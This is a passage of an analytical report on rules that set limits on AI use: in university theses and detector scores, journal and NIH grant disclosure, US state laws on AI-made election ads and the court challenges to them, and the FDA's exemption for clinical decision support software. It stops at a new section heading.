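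In May 2026 Chinese universities also received national guidance, the *Guide to the Use of AI Tools in Graduate Theses and Practical Work*, which contains no percentage threshold. The guide lets graduate students use AI to gather information, process data and improve their wording, but the central argument and the original contribution must be their own. Students must supply a statement that names each tool, its version and its purpose, and explains how they checked the results. Examiners should normally question them about the statement at the defence. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the degree. The guide leaves detailed rules to each university, so it does not abolish the caps.

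The retreat is far from complete. Lanzhou introduced its limits on trial in January 2026, and Jimei's finance school issued its 30% rule that September, four months after the national guide. In South Africa, the University of the Free State went further than Beijing Normal University and stopped using AI detection software in all faculties from 1 July 2026, amid concern about its accuracy and consistency (du Toit, 2026).

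### Rules about what the AI did

Many universities regulate which tasks students may use AI for, rather than how much they use it. Fudan University bars students from using AI for research design, data collection, making images or writing the thesis, and a serious violation can mean a failing grade (CGTN, 2025). Northwest A&F University (2025) forbids undergraduates to generate the abstract, body or acknowledgements with AI, but with a supervisor's consent they may use it to polish or translate parts of the text. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Guiding Opinions on the Use of AI Tools in Graduate Theses* (2025) bars students from using AI to plan the structure, the research or new methods, and from pasting AI-generated text into the thesis. Students must describe their AI use in an appendix and keep important inputs and outputs in case someone checks.

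These function tests fit the purpose of a thesis better than a percentage does, because a paragraph that sets out the research design may be a small part of the text but a large part of what the university wants to assess. Lanzhou uses both kinds of rule, so even a thesis well below the university's percentage cap breaks the rules if AI directly generated the core ideas, the analysis or the conclusions.

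Editing can be hard to distinguish from drafting. Li Yuanze, a student at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, says he sets out all his ideas in everyday language and then has a language model turn them into academic prose. He could call this polishing because every idea is his, but a strict supervisor could call it drafting because the model wrote the sentences. Li's method resembles that of the woman with the library article, who also gave the chatbot her own notes.

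Chinese academics disagree about such cases. In Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Where Exactly Is the Boundary of AI-Assisted Thesis Writing?* (2026), Wang Feng says that using AI for an outline, a first draft or final polishing should not count as having it ghostwrite the whole work. In the same discussion, Zhang Linghan would require disclosure whenever AI text goes directly into the body, and she asks whether the student's own contribution is substantive and dominant. Tsinghua University's principles of November 2025 are stricter than Wang Feng's position. They forbid students to submit AI-generated text that they have copied or merely paraphrased, according to Wang Jingxuan's *When AI Becomes a "Research Partner"* (2026).

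Teachers can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting a rule for each assignment. Perkins, Furze and colleagues (2024) designed *The Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale* for this purpose. Its original version has five levels, from no AI to full use of AI. At the second level, students may use AI to brainstorm and plan, but the submitted text must contain no AI output. At the third, they may use AI to improve writing they have already done, and must attach their unedited version so that the teacher can see what the AI changed without having to estimate it from the final text.

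American universities have moved towards such rules. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of materials from more than 30,000 US courses, which found that teachers increasingly permitted AI for certain tasks instead of banning it. University at Buffalo's *AI Use in Dissertations, Theses and Capstones* required every graduate programme to publish its own rules by autumn 2026, because appropriate use differs by discipline. A student who takes courses in two departments may therefore have to follow different rules in each.

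### *Harris v. Adams*

Courts have said little about where the limit on AI use should be, but an American case shows what evidence can support a finding that a student exceeded it. In December 2023 two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts were preparing a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for an advanced history course. They used an AI feature of the writing program Grammarly and submitted generated text as their own. The school gave one of them failing grades for two parts of the project and a Saturday detention, but let him start the project again on his own. His parents sued the superintendent and other officials, arguing among other things that the student handbook had contained no rule on AI.

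The school's evidence included a flag on the script from Turnitin, a program that checks for plagiarism and AI text. The revision history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The script also cited books that did not exist. The handbook prohibited the unauthorised use of technology and passing off another author's language as one's own, and teachers had given students a written policy on AI that autumn.

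On 20 November 2024 Paul Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused to order the school to change the grade and clear the student's record while the case continued, because he thought the parents were unlikely to win. In his view, the students had copied AI text into the script without attribution, which went beyond using AI to find a topic or identify sources. He did not believe that a capable student would have thought this honest under any standard. The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

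Levenson in effect applied a function test, although the handbook did not explicitly contain one. He did not need to decide whether Turnitin's score was reliable, because the revision history and the invented books supported the same conclusion. Few of the Chinese students who dispute their scores face evidence like that. Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University of China, recalls a student with an AI rate of 70% who asked which sentences came from AI and what proved it. Li told China Youth Daily that he regards such scores only as a reference (*AI Makes Papers Easier to Write*, 2026).

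### What journals require authors to declare

Academic journals mostly permit AI and ask authors to declare it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the January 2025 policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited authors from using AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and bans remained very rare.

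The duty to declare AI use usually has an exception for light editing. Springer Nature's journals do not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which the publisher defines as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting its grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The exception does not cover creating content. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. *Science*, by contrast, allows AI to assist with writing but expects authors to declare it, according to He and Bu. Lin reports that the declaration form for theses at Taiwan's National Kaohsiung Normal University covers AI help with code or charts, but not spelling, simple polishing or the format of references.

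Springer Nature's exception applies only when a human wrote the starting text. A researcher who has a model smooth her rough paragraph need not declare it, but she should if the model produced the same paragraph from her five bullet points. Neither a reader nor an editor could tell the two paragraphs apart without the earlier draft. The exception also widens in practice as models improve, because a good model asked only for better style may make unnoticed changes that strengthen an argument. Gao Yandong, a researcher at the Zhejiang Institute of Public Policy, suggests that authors must recheck their work if polishing has changed an argument's meaning.

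Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and three other publishers tried to agree on common limits by producing the *Guideline on the Boundaries of AIGC Usage in Academic Publishing 2.0* (2025) with the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute. Authors may still find a declaration hard to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, when authors have to reconstruct what they did and worry about how it will look.

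### The NIH rule on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, does not regard an application as the applicant's original work if the application, or any section of it, is "substantially developed by AI". This threshold is set by an agency policy, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), which covers applications due from 25 September 2025. Researchers may still use AI for limited help preparing applications.

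The notice does not define "substantially". The word appears to limit the share of the work done by AI, and because the limit applies to each section, an applicant cannot offset an AI-written research plan by writing other sections herself. "Developed" is less clear. If it refers to the wording, a researcher who had a model translate her whole proposal into English might violate the rule. If it refers to the ideas, she would comply, but someone who took a hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote every word herself would not. The second reading fits better with the notice's emphasis on original ideas.

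An author who discloses that AI drafted part of a paper has usually done what the journal asked, but the same disclosure in a grant application gives the NIH a reason to reject it. Applicants therefore have more to lose from disclosing AI use, and the NIH has to find violations largely by itself. It has said that it will use detection technology. If it discovers AI-developed material after making an award, it may refer the case for investigation as research misconduct, disallow costs or end the grant.

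### The gap between use and disclosure

He and Bu studied whether journal policies change what researchers do. They collected 5.2 million papers published in the 5,114 journals between January 2021 and June 2025, and estimated the proportion of AI content from the abstracts. Their method compares patterns of wording across large groups of papers, so it can estimate AI use for a group but not for an individual author. Three other techniques, including counts of words that AI tends to overuse, showed similar trends.

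AI content rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without an AI policy, and He and Bu found no significant difference in their monthly growth rates. The rise was faster in the physical sciences and among authors from countries where English is not the main language, but a policy made no visible difference within these groups either.

They then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for declarations. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. Only 0.01% of papers carried such a declaration in early 2023, and the rate had reached 0.43% by the first three months of 2025. In those months, the estimated proportion of AI content was still about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies that AI accounted for roughly 17% of the content. He and Bu cite a similar estimate from *Nature*, that about 14% of the biomedical abstracts indexed in 2024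 contained telltale AI wording.

He and Bu describe the ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. That goes a little beyond their data, because the 17% is a share of content, not of papers. If many authors each used AI for a few sentences, more than 17% of papers would contain AI text, and the gap between use and disclosure would be wider.

Other features of the study make the gap look larger than it is. He and Bu acknowledge that their method cannot separate polishing from drafting, so their estimate includes copy-editing that some publishers tell authors not to declare. They also counted declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask for them just before the references, and a few in a cover letter that readers never see. Even so, these omissions would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 40 to 1.

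The finding that policies had no effect is less certain. He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each journal had adopted it, so some papers in the "policy" group appeared before their journal had a policy. They also had to treat all policies alike. A rule that permits AI and asks for a declaration can work without reducing AI use, so the disclosure rate is a better measure of its effect. About two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the same as those journals' share of the whole sample. This is weak evidence because there were so few declarations, but it doesn't suggest that asking authors to disclose made them much more likely to do so.

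### Limits on the number of submissions

In the same 2025 notice, the NIH also limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year. It can enforce this limit without knowing whether anyone used AI. The NIH had seen one investigator submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Few researchers had ever submitted more than six in a year, so the limit doesn't affect most of them.

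Publishers face a similar increase. Yang Pingping of IOP Publishing, owned by Britain's Institute of Physics, said in October 2026 that submissions had grown by 55% in three years while the proportion fit for peer review had fallen from 63.5% to 44.5%. For every 100 papers it received three years earlier, the publisher now receives 155. About 69 of these are fit for review, up from 64, and editors must reject the other 86, up from about 36. Yang blamed paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, as well as AI, so the figures do not isolate AI's effect.

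Anyone can count applications, so a limit like the NIH's avoids disputes about detectors and the meaning of "substantially". It also does not change as models improve. But it restricts a productive researcher who never uses AI as much as one who generates an application every week, and it does not stop someone from submitting a single application written entirely by a chatbot. The NIH has kept its rule on AI-developed applications alongside the limit of six because the limit protects reviewers' time but does not show whose ideas an application contains.

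## Election advertising: which AI-made ads need a disclaimer

A political committee in California must add a disclaimer to an advertisement if it uses AI to make an opponent appear to say something she never said. It does not have to disclose that a chatbot wrote the whole script. State legislators have mostly worried that voters will mistake a fabricated scene for a real one, while universities and grant agencies want to know whose work they are reading.

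In July 2026, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with laws on AI-generated election content. Federal law does not yet regulate AI-generated election ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most of the state laws require a disclaimer, but Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. MultiState also lists Oregon as having a ban, but officials there are enforcing a disclosure requirement. State laws generally use "deepfake" to mean a fake depiction of a person, while the EU's definition also covers fake depictions of other real things.

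### What the statutes cover

The lowest threshold is any use of generative AI. Tennessee's legislature passed House Bill 1513 in its 2026 session. According to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026), the bill requires an ad made entirely or partly with generative AI to carry a disclaimer that it was made "in whole or in part" using AI. Wisconsin uses the phrase "substantially produced in whole or in part", which has been in force since March 2024 according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. "Substantially" raises the threshold and "in part" lowers it again, so a court would have to decide which matters more.

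California's legislators began with similar wording and then narrowed it. As first introduced, *CA AB2355* would have required any person or organisation to label a covered ad as "generated, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence". *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), the version in force since January 2025, binds only political committees and applies to ads containing images, audio or video "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

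The statute defines that phrase by the effect of AI's involvement, not by its share of the content. An image or recording qualifies if AI created it entirely and it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. It also qualifies if AI altered it in a way that would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" of it than of the unaltered version. Changing one word in a recorded speech could therefore trigger the duty. Recolouring every pixel of a photograph normally would not, because the statute excludes immaterial changes, including "a cosmetic adjustment, color edit, cropped image, or resized image".

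The word "entirely" may leave a gap. Suppose a designer uses AI to generate a realistic picture of a riot, then paints a candidate's banner into it by hand. AI did not create the whole picture, and no authentic original exists for comparison. A court might treat the generated riot as a separate image, but a committee could argue that the picture falls outside both definitions.

Oregon's Senate Bill 1571 depends more directly on what viewers would believe. According to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026), it requires a disclosure for "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" when the event shown "did not actually occur". Vermont adopted a similar law in March 2026. Its label must state that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". This gives voters more information than California's label, which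 discloses only that the committee used AI. Vermont's label refers to "digital technology" rather than AI.

The table applies three of these wordings to the same four ads. The answers are interpretations of the text, since no court has ruled on these examples.

| Ad | Made "in whole or in part" with AI (Tennessee) | "Generated or substantially altered" (California) | What "a reasonable person would believe" (Oregon) |
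|---|---|---|---|
| AI stock footage of two strangers shaking hands | Disclaimer | Disclaimer, if it looks real | Probably none |
| Real photograph with AI colour correction | Disclaimer, if the tool uses generative AI | None | None |
| Opponent's cloned voice speaking invented words | Disclaimer | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| AI video of a candidate as Batman | Disclaimer | Probably none | Probably none |

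The California and Oregon statutes may treat the handshake footage differently, though hardly any voter would care whether the two people exist. A California committee should label a convincing handshake because it falsely appears authentic. In Oregon, whether the footage needs a label depends on what "a real individual" means. If the phrase means an identifiable person, no label is needed, but a stricter official could apply it to anyone viewers would take to be real.

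It is less clear whether an ad needs a disclaimer when the speaker has agreed to have her voice cloned. For example, a candidate who has lost her voice might have AI read her own script in an imitation of it. The recording would not mislead anyone about her views, but California and Oregon could both require a disclaimer because it would sound authentic and she would never have spoken the words. Minnesota's ban would not apply because it covers only unauthorised deepfakes. In a related case, Oregon officials are investigating whether a candidate for a county commission used AI-generated images of herself in campaign materials.

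### Videos too outlandish to believe

Oregon's other investigation concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in May 2026. He posted unlabelled AI videos of his political rivals on social media. One shows Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes and Representative Janelle Bynum with claws, menacing children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. The clip had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July, and commenters quickly recognised it as AI-generated.

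Lockwood can argue under Oregon's law that no reasonable person would believe the scene took place, whereas he would have little to argue about under a share test. He also relies on the statute's exemption for satire and parody. If investigators conclude that he broke the law, they can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000.

His argument fits the statute's wording well, but it relies on the gap in effect tests that Fábrega and colleagues described. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the ad-tracking Wesleyan Media Project, says misinformation in a political ad may influence voters even when they recognise the ad as AI. A disclaimer would not help those voters much, since they already know the ad is AI.

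### Time windows, intent and exemptions

An ad that meets the definition may still not need a disclaimer, depending on when it ran or who made it. Most states with a time limit apply their laws only in the 90 days before an election. Texas's window is 30 days, and Colorado's is 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. California's AB 2355 has no window. A short window restricts less speech and covers the period when a campaign has the least time to correct a lie, but it leaves the same fake video unregulated if it runs a day before the window opens.

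Some states require proof that the distributor intended to deceive. Others hold distributors liable if they knew or should have known that the content was fabricated. Minnesota's statute requires an intent to injure the candidate or influence the election. A campaign would struggle to deny that it intended to influence the election, since that is the purpose of its advertising. The requirement gives more protection to someone who forwards a video as a curiosity.

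Many statutes explicitly exempt satire, and others exclude most of it by covering only realistic depictions. Most states also let news broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine reporting, though they often require a warning if there is doubt about whether a recording is real.

In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, supporters of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, made viral AI videos of him as Batman and as a Jedi. Wilson and Woynerowski explain in *Don't California My Arizona* that AB 2355 did not apply because individuals, not committees, had made the videos. Even a committee could probably have left the Batman video unlabelled, because nobody would have taken it for authentic footage.

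### Colorado's metadata rule

Colorado requires the disclosure to appear in the file's metadata as well as in a visible or audible disclaimer. The metadata must also identify the AI tool used to create the deepfake and the date and time of its use. Washington also requires a label in the metadata.

Researchers have needed records of this kind. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes having to look through ads for a small grey line reading "digitally created". A keyword search of the exported ads did not work because the metadata did not include the AI labels. A rule like Colorado's could make such a search possible if the platforms preserved the information and let researchers see it.

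The metadata would not be enough to determine whether an ad needed a disclaimer, because an image generator's name and a timestamp do not show whether a designer used the generator to tidy a background or to invent a crime scene. The metadata would also exist only if the campaign had already accepted that its ad was a deepfake and complied.

### California's two other laws

On the day he signed AB 2355, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two stricter bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Christopher Kohls challenged both in federal court that month. Kohls had made an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential nominee, which Elon Musk reposted on X. Newsom had responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee joined the litigation.

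AB 2655 would have made large online platforms block deceptive election content and label some other fake material. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Wilson and Woynerowski report that the decision is on appeal. The Section 230 defence does not depend on the extent of AI involvement, and a platform could raise it even if its users had faked every video by hand.

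AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing "materially deceptive" depictions of candidates, election officials, voting machines or ballots if the depictions were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine public confidence in an election. The court struck it down later the same month under the First Amendment. Because the law regulated speech by its content, the court applied strict scrutiny, which required California to show that it was pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

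The court accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but objected to how the law did it, as Lyons (2025) explains in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. The law punished speech that was likely to cause harm, whether or not it did, and let anyone who received the content sue. It exempted satire only if the satire carried a prominent label, which the court said "would kill the joke". On a phone, the label could fill the screen. The court thought California could instead pay for public education or rely on fact-checking, including X's community notes and AI tools such as Grok.

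Neither law explicitly mentions AI, as Levi, Rosen and colleagues (2024) point out in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content*. A skilled editor who faked a recording without AI could have violated AB 2839. The court therefore did not need to decide how much AI involvement justifies a duty. Its rulings on the two laws did not strike down AB 2355.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

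Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to an ordinary disclaimer law. It prohibited "materially deceptive" election media, whether made with AI or other digital technology, unless the media carried a notice that it had been manipulated and that it showed something that did not happen. Violators risked fines and jail. The law applied from February of each election year until the vote, much longer than 90 days.

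On 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law in a case brought by the Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien. The Washington Times (2026) quotes her finding that the law discriminated by content and speaker. Hawaii had exempted broadcasters and cable operators, but legislators had rejected requests to exempt satire. Park also found the law too vague, because it covered media that posed a "risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, and officials could assess that risk according to their own biases. She found that Hawaii had not shown that educating voters would work less well than the law.

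Wiley Rein's alert attributes the court defeats of the California and Hawaii laws to missing exemptions for satire. That explanation is incomplete, because California's AB 2839 did exempt labeled satire and both judges had other objections. The most important point for other states is Judge Park's holding that a mandatory disclaimer is compelled speech because it changes the speaker's message. If other courts extend that reasoning from satire to ordinary attack ads, they could strike down disclaimer laws with much narrower definitions.

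Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked a court to suspend it while her challenge continued. The court refused, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision on 9 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking, which made her request look less urgent. The ruling does not establish that the ban is constitutional, and a later court could still strike it down for reasons like those given in California and Hawaii.

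### Objections to the AI threshold itself

The successful challenges concerned harm, satire, compelled labels, who could sue, and platform liability. A challenge to the AI threshold would raise different arguments. An advertiser in Tennessee might argue that a label on AI stock footage forces her to speak without preventing any deception. An advertiser in Wisconsin might argue that she cannot tell when AI has "substantially" produced an ad. Either could add that the state leaves her rival free to stage the same false scene with actors instead of AI.

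The recent rulings suggest that Tennessee's threshold would be harder to defend than Oregon's under strict scrutiny, because it covers many ads that mislead nobody. But Tennessee's is easier to apply, since a campaign knows whether it used generative AI. Under Oregon's, the campaign has to predict what officials will think a reasonable person would believe. Park's worry about biased enforcement might also apply to the officials' judgment, although judging whether a scene looks real leaves less room for political preference than judging whether it might damage a reputation.

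### The case for disclosure

In its bill analysis, *AB 2355* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee defended disclosure by pointing to people's use of photographs, audio and video as "powerful evidence of what truly took place". A voter may accept a recording of a candidate's voice as proof of what he said when she would not accept an opponent's description of it.

In court, the state argued that the deepfakes it regulated were lies that caused "specific tangible harms" and that the First Amendment did not protect them. It presented AB 2839 as an extension of the law on fraud and defamation. The state cited robocalls in 2024 that imitated President Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. This is a strong example because the polls may close before a fact-check reaches the people who heard the call, but it supports a law against deceiving people about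 voting better than one as broad as AB 2839.

Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's disclaimer law, thinks it has already prevented more damaging AI ads. AI parodies in the state's 2026 campaign showed Republican politicians making puns on the name of Mike Cox, a candidate for governor. Bierlein told Michigan Public (2026) that someone could easily have made the same people look real and say seriously damaging things. The law may have encouraged campaigns to choose obvious jokes over realistic fakes, but candidates in other states also made cartoonish videos, so the parodies alone are weak evidence that the law had this effect.

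The lawyers Wilson and Woynerowski recommend Arizona's approach. The state's SB 1359 requires a disclosure on "deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes" of candidates in the 90 days before an election, and exempts satire and parody. Another statute, HB 2394, lets a candidate sue over a digital impersonation. The usual remedy is a court declaration that the recording is fake, rather than damages, and the court must rule on an emergency request within two business days. Only the person depicted can sue, which avoids one of the faults a court found in AB 2839.

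A quick declaration suits an election better than a damages award two years later. Wilson and Woynerowski conclude that the Arizona laws satisfy the First Amendment, but they cite no ruling on those laws, and SB 1359 still compels a disclaimer. Its fine is only $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, so an ad that ran unlabelled for the full 90 days would cost its maker $2,025 in fines. The 220 AI-made videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October 2026 cost their sponsors more than $600,000 each on average, so a campaign could easily pay Arizona's fine as an advertising expense.

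### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count that Deck (2026) cites in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified 33 ads costing about $20 million by May, 164 costing just under $80 million by early September, and 220 costing more than $137 million by 11 October.

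Some of these ads used AI only in place of stock footage. In the Texas Senate race, however, Ken Paxton's campaign used it to show his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The Wesleyan count includes any ad made at least partly with AI, so it counts both kinds of ad equally.

More than 70% of the 220 videos had no AI disclaimer. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that the proportion was 69% in September, but that those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors therefore spent more, on average, on an unlabelled ad than on a labelled one.

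The true proportion without a disclaimer is probably higher. Wesleyan's researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for visual signs of AI, so they counted an unlabelled ad only if a journalist or researcher noticed the AI. They probably missed subtle uses such as generated backgrounds, many of which would not need a disclaimer in a state like Oregon.

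### How many ads legally needed a disclaimer

Nobody appears to have published a count of the ads that were legally required to carry a disclaimer. Wesleyan's September release and Rogelberg's account of the October figures both report how many ads lacked one, but neither separates violations from ads that no law covered. The 70% figure therefore does not show how often campaigns broke the law.

Nineteen states had no law on AI election content in July. For example, Higginbotham (2026) reports in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that AI-made ads ran in Kansas's U.S. Senate race and a Missouri House race, and that neither state requires disclosure. Texas prohibits certain deepfakes, labelled or not, but only in the last 30 days before an election. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the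 missing disclosure to this patchwork of state laws.

Labelled ads are not a measure of legal compliance either. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that some campaigns disclose AI use when no law requires it. Most social media platforms also have their own disclosure rules for political ads, so a campaign may add a label to satisfy Facebook's or YouTube's rules rather than a state's law.

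At least one unlabelled ad has led to a formal complaint. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and have a conversation that makes them look bad. The video names Blakeman's campaign as its sponsor but does not mention AI, although New York law requires AI disclosures in political communications, as Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about his AI ads in August.

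To estimate how many of the other ads broke the law, researchers would need to know where and when each one ran and who paid for it. Wesleyan's data on sponsors and spending would help. For each ad in a state with a law like Oregon's, researchers would also have to decide whether a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

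## Medical devices: when software advice is regulated

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device by looking at its purpose and whether its maker expects clinicians to rely on it instead of their own judgment. American device law sets no limit on how much of a medical decision AI may produce, so the FDA applies the same test to a program that ranks arthritis treatments with a language model as to one that uses a few handwritten rules. The manufacturer of a program that counts as a device must meet federal safety requirements, which can include FDA review before sale. Hospitals can use other programs without the FDA having examined them.

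The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including programs for billing and appointments. It also excludes some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors and other health professionals about their patients.

### The four conditions

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), which the federal site govinfo publishes with the rest of the statute, decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

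1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
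4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Whether software meets the conditions on input depends largely on who interprets the raw data. If a radiologist writes that a scan shows a suspicious lesion, the FDA treats her report as medical information, and exempt software may use it. Software that finds the lesion in the scan is a device because it analyses a medical image. Similarly, exempt software may use a doctor's note that a patient has an irregular heartbeat, but not the electrical trace behind that note.

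How often someone takes a measurement also matters. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. It treats five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor as a pattern, but not a lung patient's average daily step count.

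The exemption covers advice to health professionals only. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, though under other policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. The government can withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software if it finds that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

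### What a clinician must be able to review

The fourth condition, on independent review, is the hardest for AI products to meet. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state the software's intended users and patients and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical validation. For each patient, the software should show which data are missing or unexpected. Manufacturers may take another approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis for the advice.

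Two of the FDA's examples illustrate this. One program, which the FDA does not consider a device, lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, explains how the patient fits their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It doesn't disclose which information it uses from the record, how the training cases were distributed by factors such as breast density, or which variables most influenced its advice. The FDA considers this program a device, even though it also gives a list of options to a trained professional who has time to consider them.

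A language model resembles the mammogram program more than the kidney program, which can show the rule it applied. A language model computes its answer from billions of weights, and the reasons it gives for a diagnosis may not describe how it reached that answer. This does not automatically make it a device, because the FDA asks for a summary of the method and accepts machine learning as a method. The clinician needs enough information to judge the recommendation for herself, so a model that points to the relevant test results and quotes a current guideline would be more likely to avoid device regulation than one that gives only a diagnosis and a confidence score.

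The consultancy Hardian Health says in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the guidance assesses what tools are used for, not how they work. This is right about the advice a tool gives and who receives it, but less accurate about the review condition, because a manufacturer that can't describe its method and data will struggle to meet that condition.

Because the review condition concerns the software's purpose, the statute leaves open how well doctors check AI advice in practice.

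### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

In its September 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces, the FDA interpreted "recommendation" narrowly. Software could offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, but it was a device if it gave a single diagnosis, a treatment plan for a particular patient, or a risk score. In the FDA's view, such software directed the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it.

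The FDA based this view on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. In its guidance, the FDA argued that this is more likely when the software gives a single answer, because a clinician is then more inclined to accept it without considering other information.

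Critics replied that Congress had not written this requirement into the statute, which refers to "recommendations" and does not mention lists. The current chairman of the Senate's health committee was among those who thought the FDA had added unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt reports a more practical complaint, that developers had to offer an artificial choice even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. For example, if a guideline recommended one antibiotic, a developer could avoid regulation by having the software show a worse one as well.

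The FDA replaced the guidance in January 2026. The new version still treats software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive as a device. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the second program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

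The revision also slightly reduces how much manufacturers are expected to explain. The 2022 version recommended plain-language background on a program's inputs, logic, datasets and validation. The 2026 version refers to "underlying sources", lets manufacturers adjust the level of detail to the user and warns against overloading clinicians with information. It still recommends describing the data and the validation results, so labeling the method "AI" isn't enough.

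Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) calls the new reading of the recommendation condition major, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The definition of a device has hardly changed, but the FDA now intends not to enforce its requirements for a group of products it previously meant to regulate. Those products are still legally devices, so the FDA could resume enforcement by issuing new guidance, whereas regulating software that the statute exempts would take a formal order. A company that sells a tool giving a single answer is therefore less protected from future regulation than one whose tool gives a list of options.

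### Is a single recommendation more dangerous?

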